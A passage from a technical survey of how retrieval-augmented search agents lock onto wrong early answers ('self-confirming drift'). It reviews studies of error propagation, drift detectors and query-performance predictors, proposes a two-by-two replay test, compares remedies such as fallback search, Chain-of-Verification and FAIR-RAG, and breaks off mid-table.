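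Astaraki and colleagues also measured whether key entities in the partial answer, such as chemical formulas, carried over into the next query. They counted a "carry-drop" when the partial answer contained at least one such entity and the next query contained none of them. They introduced this as an indicator of drift, reasoning that a model that loses track of its entities cannot follow a chain of facts.

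The rate peaked at the second search, reaching 47.2% for GPT-4o, and fell over the third, fourth and fifth. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this peak as self-correction, in which models discard weak early hypotheses, and the later decline as the model settling on the right chain. They therefore interpret the event as a strength, although it is defined as a fault.

The rate alone does not establish either reading. The measure starts at the second search, because the first has no partial answer before it, so the "peak" is the first value in a declining series. A run with a distractor latch would also show a low rate later, because its queries keep repeating the same wrong entity.

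To decide between the readings, researchers would need to know whether each entity was correct:

| Entity in the partial answer | Next query keeps it | Next query drops it |
|---|---|---|
| On the correct path | Progress along the chain | Drift |
| Not on the correct path | Possible self-confirming drift | Correction |

The test set includes intermediate answers, so researchers can classify each entity dropped or kept at the second search as right or wrong. If most of the dropped entities were wrong and most of the kept ones right, that would strongly support the self-correction reading. Researchers would also need to check whether, on the same question, runs that dropped the entity found the missing fact more often than runs that kept it. Without these data, the carry-drop rate is weak evidence that loops correct their own early mistakes, although the accuracy results show that they often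 reach the right answer.

### Wrong answers with the right evidence

In 87.3% of wrong answers, the correct entity or claim had appeared in the retrieved passages at some point, but the model chose another entity from the text, gave a vague answer or merged several entities. Astaraki and colleagues call this composition failure. Its share of wrong answers ranged from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 95.6% for Mistral Large. Composition failures in runs that had retrieved evidence for every hop made up 58.6% of all wrong answers.

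These figures limit how many errors bad queries could have caused by keeping needed information out of the search results. At most 12.7% of errors could have come from queries that kept the right answer out of every search, since that is the share in which the answer never appeared. At most 41.4% could have come from queries that missed any required fact, since the rest were composition failures with every hop retrieved. Many of those gaps will have other causes, such as a weak retriever or a model that stopped too early.

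The limits do not cover a query that retrieves false support alongside the right answer. Xie and colleagues showed that even one agreeing document can help a model keep its original answer when others contradict it. Such a run would count as a composition failure, even though the query contributed to it. Distinguishing the query's effect from a composition failure would require counting the passages that support each candidate answer, as well as checking that the right one appeared.

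Poor memory management may also cause some composition failures. By the fifth search, the prompt holds only 18 of the 50 passages retrieved. A passage with the right answer could appear in the second search and be missing from the prompt when the model writes its final answer.

*DetouR* (2026), which proposes a way for search agents to follow associations between pages, separates these possibilities by sorting wrong answers into those where a required page was never retrieved, those where one was retrieved but left out of the prompt, and those where every required page was in the prompt. The last group made up 55% of wrong answers on 2WikiMultihopQA and 57% on HotpotQA, close to the 58.6% in the chemistry study. Retrieved pages left out of the prompt accounted for less than 2% of wrong answers, though this system deliberately keeps almost everything it retrieves.

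Many of these errors would happen without a loop. Given only the required pages, the model in *DetouR* matched the reference answer on 48.8% and 57.3% of questions in the two test sets, although exact matching also rejects some correct answers with different wording. Retrieving more doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. When Pagadala and colleagues increased the number of results per search from five to 20 after a wrong hint, the share of answer-containing pages that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

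### Where the first error occurs

An analysis of wrong answers can miss an early error that led to later ones. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for errors throughout 2,790 runs. They gave 465 difficult questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each model in two agent frameworks. They divided every run into stretches that each had a single purpose, such as searching for one fact or choosing between candidates. Two language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them against the full run.

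The experts found at least one error in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones. In failed runs, the first error tended to fall near the beginning or the end. Errors appeared in 2.9% of the stretches in which the agent searched, 60.5% of those in which it made a decision, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its final answer.

Earlier mistakes may lead to bad searches more often than the low error rate for searching suggests. The annotation rules treat a tentative hypothesis or a failed search as normal exploration, so a search for a wrong candidate may not count as an error even if an earlier mistake prompted it.

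In one run, the question described a snooker match through its scoring, the year the loser turned professional and the referee's career. Before checking all of these clues, the agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel. It then found that Zhao had turned professional in 2016 and counted this as fitting the clue about the loser, although Zhao was the winner. Three stretches of searching about the referee did not produce the date it needed, but the agent stayed with the same match and failed to answer the question.

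The experts marked the early choice and the mix-up of winner and loser as errors, but not the searches about the referee. Those searches depended on the wrong candidate, which meets the first condition for self-confirming drift. But their results didn't clearly support that candidate, so the main fault was that the agent kept it anyway.

In *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern, which they call candidate capture, in web searches for Korean information. The model commits to a plausible candidate before checking every clue, and its later searches "become confirmatory". In one run, a model had to identify a television drama and then a song from its soundtrack. It started from the clues about the song, settled on the wrong drama and returned a song from that drama's soundtrack. Lee and colleagues do not report how often candidate capture happens.

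In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 used an average of 9.2 of its ten permitted searches when it was wrong and 7.1 when it was right. Seven of the other nine models also averaged at least one more search when they were wrong. Hard questions could also explain this difference, so the researchers raised the limit to 20 searches for two models on 100 questions. The higher limit helped little, with one model's accuracy falling from 29% to 28% and the other's rising from 12% to 16%.

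### Do later searches repair the error or repeat it?

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced how errors spread through the runs of six deep research systems. They used 100 questions, most of them chosen because two other systems had made many errors on them. Language models split each run into individual claims and actions, checked the claims against the retrieved pages, and linked later errors to earlier ones.

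In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. In an open-source system from Salesforce, errors were more common towards the end. For wrong answers to the 50 short-answer questions, Zhan and colleagues also had a model pick the earliest step that caused the run to fail. In most systems, that step was usually an unsupported claim in an intermediate summary.

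Automatic methods are not very reliable at finding the first error in a run. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the best one found it in only 24.1% of runs. Zhan and colleagues used a different method and had people check 20 runs, but their findings about where errors begin still call for some caution.

The results suggest that errors spread more through repeated claims than through searches. Between 0.2% and 1.8% of the systems' actions, which include writing queries, relied on an earlier unsupported claim. At a rate of 1%, a system that takes 50 actions per run would take one such action every two runs on average. Most of the other links connect a claim to a later claim that follows from it, which fits the direct route, where a model reads and repeats its own text.

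Even a low share of such actions can do serious harm, because one bad query can redirect the rest of a run. The count also leaves out queries based on false claims that a retrieved page supports, since those claims would pass the check. Self-confirming drift can produce such claims.

Two other findings suggest why late corrections may fail. The systems used fewer passages from later searches, even when those searches returned more relevant pages. They also ignored information more often when it appeared in few passages. Among the most relevant groups of similar passages, they ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. A system could therefore be more likely to ignore a correction that appears once than a mistake that appears often. But the difference is partly due to how use was counted, because a group counted as used if the system used any passage in it. If each passage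 has a 10% chance of being used, a group of four has a 34% chance.

Neither study measures how often a later search repairs the first error. Wang and colleagues did not count recovered mistakes as errors, and Zhan and colleagues looked for the decisive step only in runs that had ended badly. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that about 27% of runs with a marked error still reached the right answer, but a run can reach the right answer without correcting its mistake, as in the raclette example.

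There is more direct evidence that agents can recover from a failed search. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which compares people and agents searching document collections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro eventually found the right document in more than 90% of cases where the first query had missed it. The rate was 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12% for GPT-4.1 Nano. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) found that agents recovered from weak evidence fastest when they refined a query or asked a follow-up question, and hardly at all when they repeated a search.

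A model can probably recover more easily from a failed search than from a false belief, because it has a reason to search again when the results are irrelevant but not when they agree with its mistake. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) tested something closer to a false belief by corrupting the content at a known hop. On HotpotQA, the agents recovered so often that too few failures remained to compare early and late corruption. That result may overstate how well agents recover on unfamiliar material. Astaraki and colleagues avoided HotpotQA partly because its questions have leaked into training data, so a model may already know the answer when it reads the corrupted text.

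## How to test a system for self-confirming drift

Final accuracy cannot show whether a system has self-confirming drift, because a system that runs neutral searches but misreads the results can get the same score.

Scoring the answer after every search gives more detail. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with the trained search agents Search-R1 and R1-Searcher. After each search, they inserted the marker that opens a final answer to make the model answer immediately. Most searches left the score unchanged. In runs that ended with a worse answer than the model would have given before searching, the score often dropped sharply in the early searches and usually did not recover. This resembles lock-in, but selecting runs that ended worse partly guarantees the pattern, because it excludes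 any run that fully recovered. The scores also show when an answer went wrong, but not whether the query, the documents or the model's reading of them was at fault.

### Comparing queries and result lists

Some measures don't need a reference answer or labelled documents, so they can run on a live system. One is the similarity between each query and the original question. Low similarity can reveal off-topic drift, but it is also normal in the later steps of a multi-hop question, as with the query "Alan Turing burial place".

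A tester can also measure how much each result list overlaps with the one before it, or with the results for the original question. Large overlap between successive lists means the search has settled, but the answer it settled on may be right or wrong.

Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft tried a similar comparison on search engines to decide when to discard an expanded query. In *A Language Modeling Framework for Selective Query Expansion*, they measured the share of the top 100 documents that the original and expanded queries had in common. Low overlap often meant that expansion had hurt the results, but it was not a reliable sign. Expansion helped the query "tourists, violence" and hurt "Lyme disease", though the overlap was nearly the same for both.

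Comparing the words in the two lists worked better. Let A be the top 100 documents for the original query and B the top 100 for the expanded one. The method picks the ten words that most distinguish A from the rest of the collection, and calculates

score = Σ P(w|A) · log₂[P(w|A) / P(w|B)] / Σ P(w|A),

where both sums run over those ten words and P(w|A) is roughly the fraction of the text in A that is the word w. If all ten words are four times as common in A as in B, the score is 2. A high score means that the expanded results have lost the vocabulary of the original ones, so the system shows the original results instead.

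Cronen-Townsend and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of random one-word queries scored below it. On the TREC 8 test set, three queries exceeded it, and expansion had hurt all three. Discarding those expansions raised mean average precision (MAP) from 0.272 to 0.281. Across seven test sets, the rule raised MAP on four and lowered it slightly on three. Expansion also hurt the query "Legionnaires' disease", but the rule missed it because documents on the wrong subject, such as soldiers or veterans, can use much of the same vocabulary.

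A large change between two lists also does not show that the second is worse. In *Predicting Query Performance via Classification*, Collins-Thompson and Bennett found that the difference between the original and expanded results was one of the most consistent predictors of expansion risk. But they defined risk as the size of the change in average precision, whether a gain or a loss. The rank correlations were between 0.20 and 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

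### Estimating drift from retrieval scores

Query performance prediction estimates the quality of a result list without relevance judgements. Shtok, Kurland and Carmel (2009), in *Predicting Query Performance by Query-Drift Estimation*, based a predictor on how widely the retriever's scores are spread:

NQC(q) = √[(1/k) · Σ (s(d) − μ)²] / s(C)

In normalized query commitment (NQC), the numerator is the standard deviation of the scores s(d) of the top k documents, where μ is their mean. Dividing by s(C), the score the whole collection would get as one long document, makes NQC values comparable across queries.

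The reasoning starts from the average of the retrieved documents. In the copper mines example, this average was (2, 2, 4, 0), and "Chile" was the word with the largest weight. Earlier work found that searching with such an average alone gives poor results, so Shtok and colleagues treat it as a typical "misleader", a non-relevant document that resembles the query.

The system does not have to build this average document to find its score. With a dot product,

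(1/k) · Σ q·d = q · [(1/k) · Σ d],

so the mean score μ is also the score of the average document. Both are 4 for the two Chilean documents. Documents that score far above μ are less likely to be misleaders, so a wide spread suggests less drift.

On five test collections, the correlation between NQC and average precision ranged from 0.38 to 0.56. On three of those collections, NQC had a higher correlation than the other two predictors tested. But *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (2025) reports that predictors correlate only weakly with actual performance, and that those designed for lexical retrievers do even worse with dense ones.

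A threshold that works on one collection may also fail on another. *QPPTK@TIREx* (Zendel, Fröbe and Faggioli, 2024) tested eight simpler predictors, which look only at the query's words and the collection's statistics. Their rank correlations with performance ranged from −0.22 to 0.37 across 23 test collections. Query length further complicates retrieval loops, where queries range from three words to a whole draft. Longer queries tend to spread the raw scores more widely without finding better documents.

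### Performance prediction in search agents

In *Am I on the Right Track?*, Tian, Fang and colleagues applied four predictors of search quality to two agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher. The agents used Wikipedia to answer 3,610 real Google questions, reading three documents per search. The retrievers were BM25, BM25 with the reranker MonoT5, and the dense retriever E5. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted quality of the first search and the F1 score of the final answer.

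| Predictor | Search-R1, BM25 | Search-R1, MonoT5 | Search-R1, E5 | R1-Searcher, BM25 | R1-Searcher, MonoT5 | R1-Searcher, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Highest document score | – | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Closeness of the top documents to each other and the query | – | – | 0.19 | – | – | 0.08 |
| Coherence of top results relative to lower ones | – | – | 0.25 | – | – | 0.03 |

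All the correlations are positive but weak, and the lowest is indistinguishable from zero with this many questions. They also cover only the first query, so they do not show whether a predictor can detect a later query that contains a mistake.

Predicted quality generally fell as a run went on. Tian, Fang and colleagues suggest this is partly because easy questions finish early, so the later averages are based on the hard ones.

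One of their examples shows how a prediction can mislead. The question was "chris cornell she's going to change the world", and the user wanted the Cornell song with that line, "Can't Change Me". Search-R1 treated the line as a title. Its second query dropped Cornell's name, its third search returned documents about a song called "Changed the World", and it answered "Eric Clapton". The highest document scores for the three searches were 0.837, 0.787 and 0.851, so by score the third search, which had drifted away from Cornell, looked better than the first, which used the user's own words.

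In the later study, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald predicted answer quality after each search on three multi-hop test sets. For Search-R1, a combination of label-free signals, including list overlap and NQC, gave a correlation of 0.36. Adding models trained on the text of earlier runs, along with the agent's confidence in its interim answer, raised this to 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in quality. Predicting how much a search had changed the answer was harder, and the best correlation was 0.32. Confidence alone gave a correlation of about 0.35 for Search-R1 but only about 0.1 for R1-Searcher.

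### Why false support can score well

These predictors measure how well the results match the query. If the query contains a mistake, documents that repeat the mistake match it well. The lighthouse example gives the following values for the top three documents:

| Measure | "Who designed the Carrow Point lighthouse?" | "Josef Hale designed the Carrow Point lighthouse." |
|---|---|---|
| Content words of the original question in the query | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
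| Highest document score | 4 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0 | 0.47 |
| NQC | 0 | 0.08 |
| Documents supporting the right answer | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The mistaken query equals or beats the neutral one on every measure except the last, which requires knowing the answer. If the next query names Hale again, it will probably return the same three documents, and the complete overlap will make the search look stable.

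Overlap with the original question's results does show the change, since the two lists share only one document, so it is the most useful of these signals for a one-step question. On a multi-hop question, however, a correct second step can produce equally low overlap. These measures can help a tester choose which runs to examine, but a good score is not evidence that a run is free of self-confirming drift.

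### An automatic detector of spreading errors

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, describes a detector called CHARM that monitors the text a system writes at each stage. It has four parts:

- A fact verifier uses a trained model to check whether the evidence from the initial search supports each stage's output.
- A consistency tracker measures how far the meaning of the text shifts between stages.
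- A confidence monitor looks for confidence that rises well above its running average.
- A trigger combines the three warning scores, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It stops the system if the total is at least 0.55.

If the verifier gives 0.9, the tracker 0.5 and the monitor 0, the total is 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.56, and the system stops. No part can stop the system alone, because even a maximum score from the verifier adds only 0.4.

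Mishra tested CHARM on 1,500 GPT-4o runs with planted errors. The errors were a false top document, a misleading hint in the model's reasoning, poisoned passages in the collection, or the removal of hedging words such as "possibly". CHARM raised an alarm no later than one stage after the planted error in 89.4% of runs. Asking the model to review its own final answer caught 12.8%.

CHARM also raised false alarms in 5.3% of clean runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common spreading errors are. If 50 of 1,000 runs contain one, CHARM would raise about 45 true alarms and 50 false ones at these rates. The clean runs all ended in correct answers, so the false alarm rate could differ for runs that fail for other reasons.

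Planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. Adding three plausible but false documents to each run in one of the test sets reduced detection from 91.2% to 84.1% and raised false alarms to 7.8%. In a small test on 50 runs that had failed without any planted error, CHARM flagged 38, and 34 of those looked like spreading errors on manual inspection. The 12 that CHARM missed contained mistakes that first appeared in the final answer.

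A more basic limit here is that CHARM does not identify how an error spread. An alarm could come from a misleading first search, from the model repeating itself, or from a query that retrieved false support. The fact verifier may miss the last case if the model's mistake was already in the first query, because the initial evidence would then agree with the mistake. Mishra also counts errors at neighbouring stages as propagation and acknowledges that distinguishing propagation from coincidence remains an open problem. Telling them apart requires changing one part of a run while keeping the rest fixed.

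### A two-by-two replay test

A replay test separates the effect of reading a mistake from the effect of searching with it. For each question, the tester takes a partial output that contains a wrong answer and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the query that the system forms from the wrong partial output, and save the documents.
2. Run a neutral query for the same fact, with the same retriever and collection, and save the same number of documents.
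3. Give each set of documents to a fresh session of the same model, once with the wrong partial output in the prompt and once without it. Keep the rest of the prompt the same, and do not let the model search again.
4. Score all four answers.

With invented accuracies, the results might be:

| Documents | Wrong output hidden | Wrong output shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gathered with the neutral query | 0.80 | 0.70 |
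| Gathered under the wrong output | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The **reading effect** is the harm from seeing the mistake when the documents are neutral, here 0.80 − 0.70, or 10 points. The **retrieval effect** is the harm from the documents when the model never sees the text used to retrieve them, here 0.80 − 0.55, or 25 points.

Together, the mistake and its documents lower the score from 0.80 to 0.35, a drop of 45 points. This is 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the extra 10 points are the **interaction**. Showing the mistake lowers the score by 10 points with neutral documents but by 20 with documents gathered under its influence. An interaction like this would fit Xie and colleagues' finding that a model is less likely to change its answer when some documents agree with it.

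An ordinary search agent is in the bottom right cell. Giving it neutral documents would raise its accuracy from 0.35 to 0.70, while hiding its earlier text would raise it only to 0.55. A system such as ITER-RETGEN, which already hides the old draft, is in the bottom left cell and could still gain 25 points from better documents. A tester who measures only final accuracy gets just one of the four numbers.

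### Labelling the documents

A query such as "George III death date" can lower accuracy simply by missing the needed fact, which is ordinary error propagation. A retrieval effect therefore does not prove that the documents supported the mistake.

The tester therefore has to label each document by the answer it supports: the right one, the wrong one, another one or none. Labellers should not know which query found the document. Drift is self-confirming only if documents supporting the wrong answer make up a larger share of those gathered under that answer than of the neutral set. The query-direction share that Xiao and Yu used is a related count. A language model can do much of the labelling, but people should check a sample, since the model may label "It was Ada Venn, not Josef Hale" as support for Hale. Copies of the same source should count as one document.

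The answers need similar labels, because a model that says it does not know has lost accuracy without adopting the mistake. If the documents gathered under "Josef Hale" make the model answer "Josef Hale" more often, the case for self-confirming drift is much stronger than if they only make it wrong more often.

### Pairing the questions

Every question should go through all four cells so that differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. They did not cancel out in the comparison of runs with and without a distractor latch.

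Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that, of 200 questions, the model answers 56 correctly only with the neutral documents and 6 correctly only with the others. The retrieval effect is (56 − 6)/200, or 25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Using different questions in each cell would give a margin of about 9 points.

The interaction is harder to measure because it combines the errors of four cells. With 200 different questions per cell, its margin of error would be about 13 points, too wide to detect an interaction of 10 points. A margin of 5 points would require about 1,300 questions per cell. Using the same questions in every cell usually reduces that number, as does averaging several answers to each question. Repeating one cell unchanged shows how much the results vary by chance.

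### Choosing the mistakes

Planting a mistake lets the tester control which wrong answer appears and how much support the collection contains for it. But the test can exaggerate drift if the planted answer has more support in the collection than the system's own mistakes usually do.

The system's own mistakes give a better estimate for ordinary use. The tester can collect them with Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald's method, which records an answer after every search. The tester keeps the wrong interim answers and the reasoning that produced them. These will come mostly from difficult questions, so the results apply to such questions and not to the whole workload.

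Running both versions on the same questions shows whether planted mistakes are a fair substitute. Replaying correct partial outputs is also worthwhile. If the documents retrieved using a correct partial output lead to higher accuracy than the neutral set does, then letting the output shape the query has a benefit that the tester should weigh against the harm.

### Controlling for length and wording

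Showing the partial output makes the prompt longer, which could lower accuracy regardless of the text's content. The cells without the wrong output should therefore contain neutral text of the same length, such as a description of the search so far that names no candidate. If this text lowers accuracy in the top left cell from 0.80 to 0.77, the reading effect is 7 points instead of 10.

The queries need a similar control. "Josef Hale designed the Carrow Point lighthouse" differs from the original question by being a statement as well as by naming Hale. A better control is "Someone designed the Carrow Point lighthouse", which changes only the name. The two sets of documents should have about the same total length. They should stay in the order the retriever returned them, because a mistaken query can do harm by moving false support to the top. Repeating the test with shuffled documents shows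 how much of the effect comes from order.

### From one round to a whole run

The replay test measures harm in runs that already contain a mistake, so the effect of that harm on overall accuracy depends on how often mistakes occur. If 30% of an agent's runs contain a wrong partial output when it writes its second query, and neutral documents would raise accuracy in those runs by 35 points, the overall gain would be 10.5 points.

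This estimate covers a single round, but later searches might repair the mistake or find more support for it. To include these later effects, a tester can copy a run at the point where the mistake appears, replace the mistake with neutral text in one copy, and let both continue. The difference in final accuracy between the two copies reflects the mistake's effect over the rest of the run, but it no longer separates the effect of searching from the effect of reading.

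## Ways to weaken the feedback and what they cost

The right remedy depends on whether a system loses more accuracy by using its mistakes as search queries or by rereading them. Most remedies also require extra searches or extra text, and extra text can make a model stop searching too soon.

### Searching again with the original question

Lin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing for Answers*, built a search agent for a collection of more than 40,000 government documents. They tested it on 1,000 questions at four levels of difficulty. Only levels 3 and 4 require reasoning to find the right documents. The agent used Qwen3-32B, could search up to five times and received five passages per search.

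On the two easier levels, the agent did worse than a single search with the user's question, which Lin and colleagues attribute to query drift. One user had left a company three years earlier and asked about recovering housing fund contributions. The agent searched for time limits on withdrawals, then for the conditions under which former employees can withdraw money. This drift was off-topic because the results were about a different procedure and did not support a false answer.

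Their remedy was a fallback search. In the first round only, the system searches with the user's own question as well as the agent's query, and adds those results. Lin and colleagues then added a tool that lets the agent delete passages it considers irrelevant. The table shows scores out of 100, judged by another language model.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
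| Single search | 89.5 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| Agent | 86.5 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Agent with fallback search | 90.0 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| Agent with fallback search and deletion | 91.5 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 89.0 |

The fallback search added 3.5 points on each of the easier levels, enough to reverse the agent's losses, and 3.0 and 2.0 points on the harder ones. A change of two or three points on one level could be chance, but the scores rose on all four. The direct overhead is one more search and up to five more passages to read.

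Those passages can also make the agent less likely to search again, which Lin and colleagues call retrieval laziness. They gave the agent results that contained only part of the answer and padded them with irrelevant passages. With 3,000 tokens of text, the agent searched again 95% of the time. This fell to 90% at 6,000 tokens, 50% at 9,000 and 25% at 12,000. A long context could therefore leave an early mistake uncorrected because the agent stops searching.

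Deleting passages keeps the context short, and it helped most on the harder levels. It can also remove necessary evidence. In one run with a much larger first search, the agent deleted nine of ten passages, including the one with the date it needed, and answered wrongly. An agent that has already reached a wrong answer might delete the documents that contradict it, though Lin and colleagues did not test this.

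They also tested a single search with no loop. It filtered passages by details such as years and places, then returned as many as the prompt could hold. It averaged 91.0, against 90.0 for the full agent. When one large search can find everything, it avoids the feedback. It is less likely to work for a question like the one about Lost Gravity, where the second search needs a name from the first.

### Why a strong tie to the original question blocks later hops

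Repeating the fallback search in every round would add nothing beyond keeping the first results in the prompt, because the same query returns the same documents from an unchanged collection. Re-anchoring is a stronger measure, used in older search engines, in which the original question also affects the ranking of every later search. On a multi-hop question, this can keep the system from finding the document it needs.

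Suppose the system has learned that Mack Rides made Lost Gravity and now searches for "Where is Mack Rides based?" It scores each document as

λ × (words shared with the original question) + (1 − λ) × (words shared with the new query).

The original question was "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The count ignores common words such as "in" and "is".

| Invented document | Shared with original | Shared with new query | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
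|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost Gravity, manufactured by Mack Rides, opened in 2016. | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Lost Gravity is a roller coaster in a Dutch park. | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Mack Rides is based in Germany. | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The document with the answer comes first at λ = 0.2 but last at λ = 0.8. A real collection may hold dozens of pages about the ride, and at λ = 0.8 they would push the answer out of a short list. ReformIR judges every document against the original question, so it could have the same problem on later hops.

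A neutral version of the current step, such as "Who designed the Carrow Point lighthouse?", is a better anchor for a later hop. FLARE's masking is meant to produce one but leaves confident errors in place. An instruction to search for counter-evidence can also help, although it made one of the models that Xiao and Yu tested less accurate. Even a neutral query for the second hop depends on the answer to the first. Searching "Where is Mack Rides based?" cannot reveal that another company built the ride, so the system would have to recheck the first hop separately. Running a neutral search alongside each of the agent's own searches roughly doubles the total.

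### Checking claims without showing the draft

Another group of remedies hides the draft from the model that checks it. The best-known early version is Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
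3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer, using the draft and the results of the checks.

In the "joint" version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt that includes the draft. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft. A third version, "factor+revise", adds a step that compares each new answer with the draft.

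The table shows results for short biographies written by Llama 65B. The last two columns are estimates, made by multiplying the average number of facts by the average share that an automatic fact-checker found supported.

| Version | Facts supported | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
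| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft raised the share of supported facts by 2.9 points over the joint version, and adding the explicit comparison raised it by another 7.7. The full method roughly halved the number of unsupported facts and lost few supported ones. It needs many more prompts, but they can run in parallel.

The wording of the checks also affected the results. On one set of list questions, checks phrased as open questions, such as "Where was she born?", worked better than yes/no checks that stated the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues saw examples in which ChatGPT tended to agree with a stated claim whether or not it was true. Naming the suspected answer can therefore bias a check even without a retriever.

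An open question can still repeat an error from the draft. If the draft wrongly identifies George III as the last Hanoverian king, the question "When did George III die?" will get a correct answer without revealing that he is the wrong king. The model also has to check how it chose the king.

Chain-of-Verification did not use search, but *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to retrieved documents. One copy of a model answers the user's question, a second turns that answer into smaller questions, and a third answers those from the documents without seeing the first copy's answer. Training with this method greatly reduced unsupported claims. But the main comparisons do not include a checker that can see that answer, so they do not show how much hiding it helped.

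The checker also reads the same documents as the model that wrote the answer. If the query "Josef Hale designed the Carrow Point lighthouse" returned three documents that name Hale, a checker that has never seen the draft will probably answer "Hale" too. A blind check therefore also needs its own neutral search.

A fresh session may not help much by itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of code and writing containing 150 planted errors, and involved no searching. Claude's reviews had an F1 score of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could be due to chance. However, Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found a fresh session better for a second review.

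Using a different model had a clearer effect. One review by Claude and one by a model from another company together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come more from adding a stronger reviewer than from adding a different one. The records for the Claude reviews are also incomplete, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

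### Searching for what is missing

A system can also base its next query on the facts it still needs, instead of on its draft. *FAIR-RAG* does this in up to three rounds:

1. The model splits the question into as many as four queries and searches with each.
2. It discards passages that do not help with the original question.
3. It lists the facts that the question requires and marks those that the remaining passages confirm.
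4. If any facts are missing, it writes new queries for them, using the confirmed facts to make the queries specific, and searches again.

The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct, on 1,000 questions from each test set. Every system used the same small model, Llama 3 8B, and the same dense retriever.

| Test set | Single search | ITER-RETGEN | IRCoT | FAIR-RAG, up to three rounds |
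|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.8 | 62.1 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue | 38.0 | 39.1 | 41.6 | 47.4 |
| TriviaQA | 79.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 83.9 |

FAIR-RAG had the best judged scores on three of the four datasets but lost to IRCoT on 2WikiMultihopQA. It had the highest F1 on all four, with 0.447 on HotpotQA against 0.370 for ITER-RETGEN. But F1 penalises extra words. IRCoT's F1 on HotpotQA was only 0.087 even though the judge accepted 63.1% of its answers, so the judged scores are probably the fairer comparison.

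Allowing three rounds instead of one increased the average text processed per HotpotQA question from 9,787 tokens to 17,281. On TriviaQA, where most questions need only one search, the judge ranked the answers lower with each additional round. FAIR-RAG was not tested without its checklist, so some of the gain may come from splitting the question or filtering the passages.

The checklist helps prevent self-confirming drift because it can describe a missing fact without naming a candidate. For the Hanover question, it would contain "the last king from the House of Hanover" and "the date of his death". But the same model writes the list and decides which items the passages confirm. If it wrongly marks the first item as confirmed with George III, the fourth step is designed to put that name into the next query, and the loop may never return to the first item. The list itself can also be wrong.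 If the model leaves out "last", several kings will fit.

The system often misjudges whether it has enough evidence. A larger language model graded these decisions as correct in 72.0% of cases on HotpotQA, 81.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 83.2% on MuSiQue and 54.4% on TriviaQA. These figures do not separate stopping too early from searching too long. A stricter rule could require a quoted passage for every confirmed item. That would expose the George III mistake if the name came from the model's memory, but it would not help with Josef Hale, because the collection contains documents that name him.

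### Independent searches

Starting several searches from the original question prevents a mistake in one search from steering the others, but the system then has to choose among their answers. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research.

Making a single GLM-4.5 run continue after its first answer more than doubled the number of searches and raised accuracy from 19% to 27%, but making models continue for even longer eventually lowered their accuracy. Independent runs had more potential. At least one of 32 runs was correct for 67% of questions, but the most common answer was correct for only 40.8%, so the system often found the right answer and failed to choose it.

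Spending the extra searches on checking worked better than spending them on more runs. Starting from eight runs, whose most common answer was right 35.7% of the time, Zeng and colleagues compared two options:

| Addition to the eight runs | Extra tool calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
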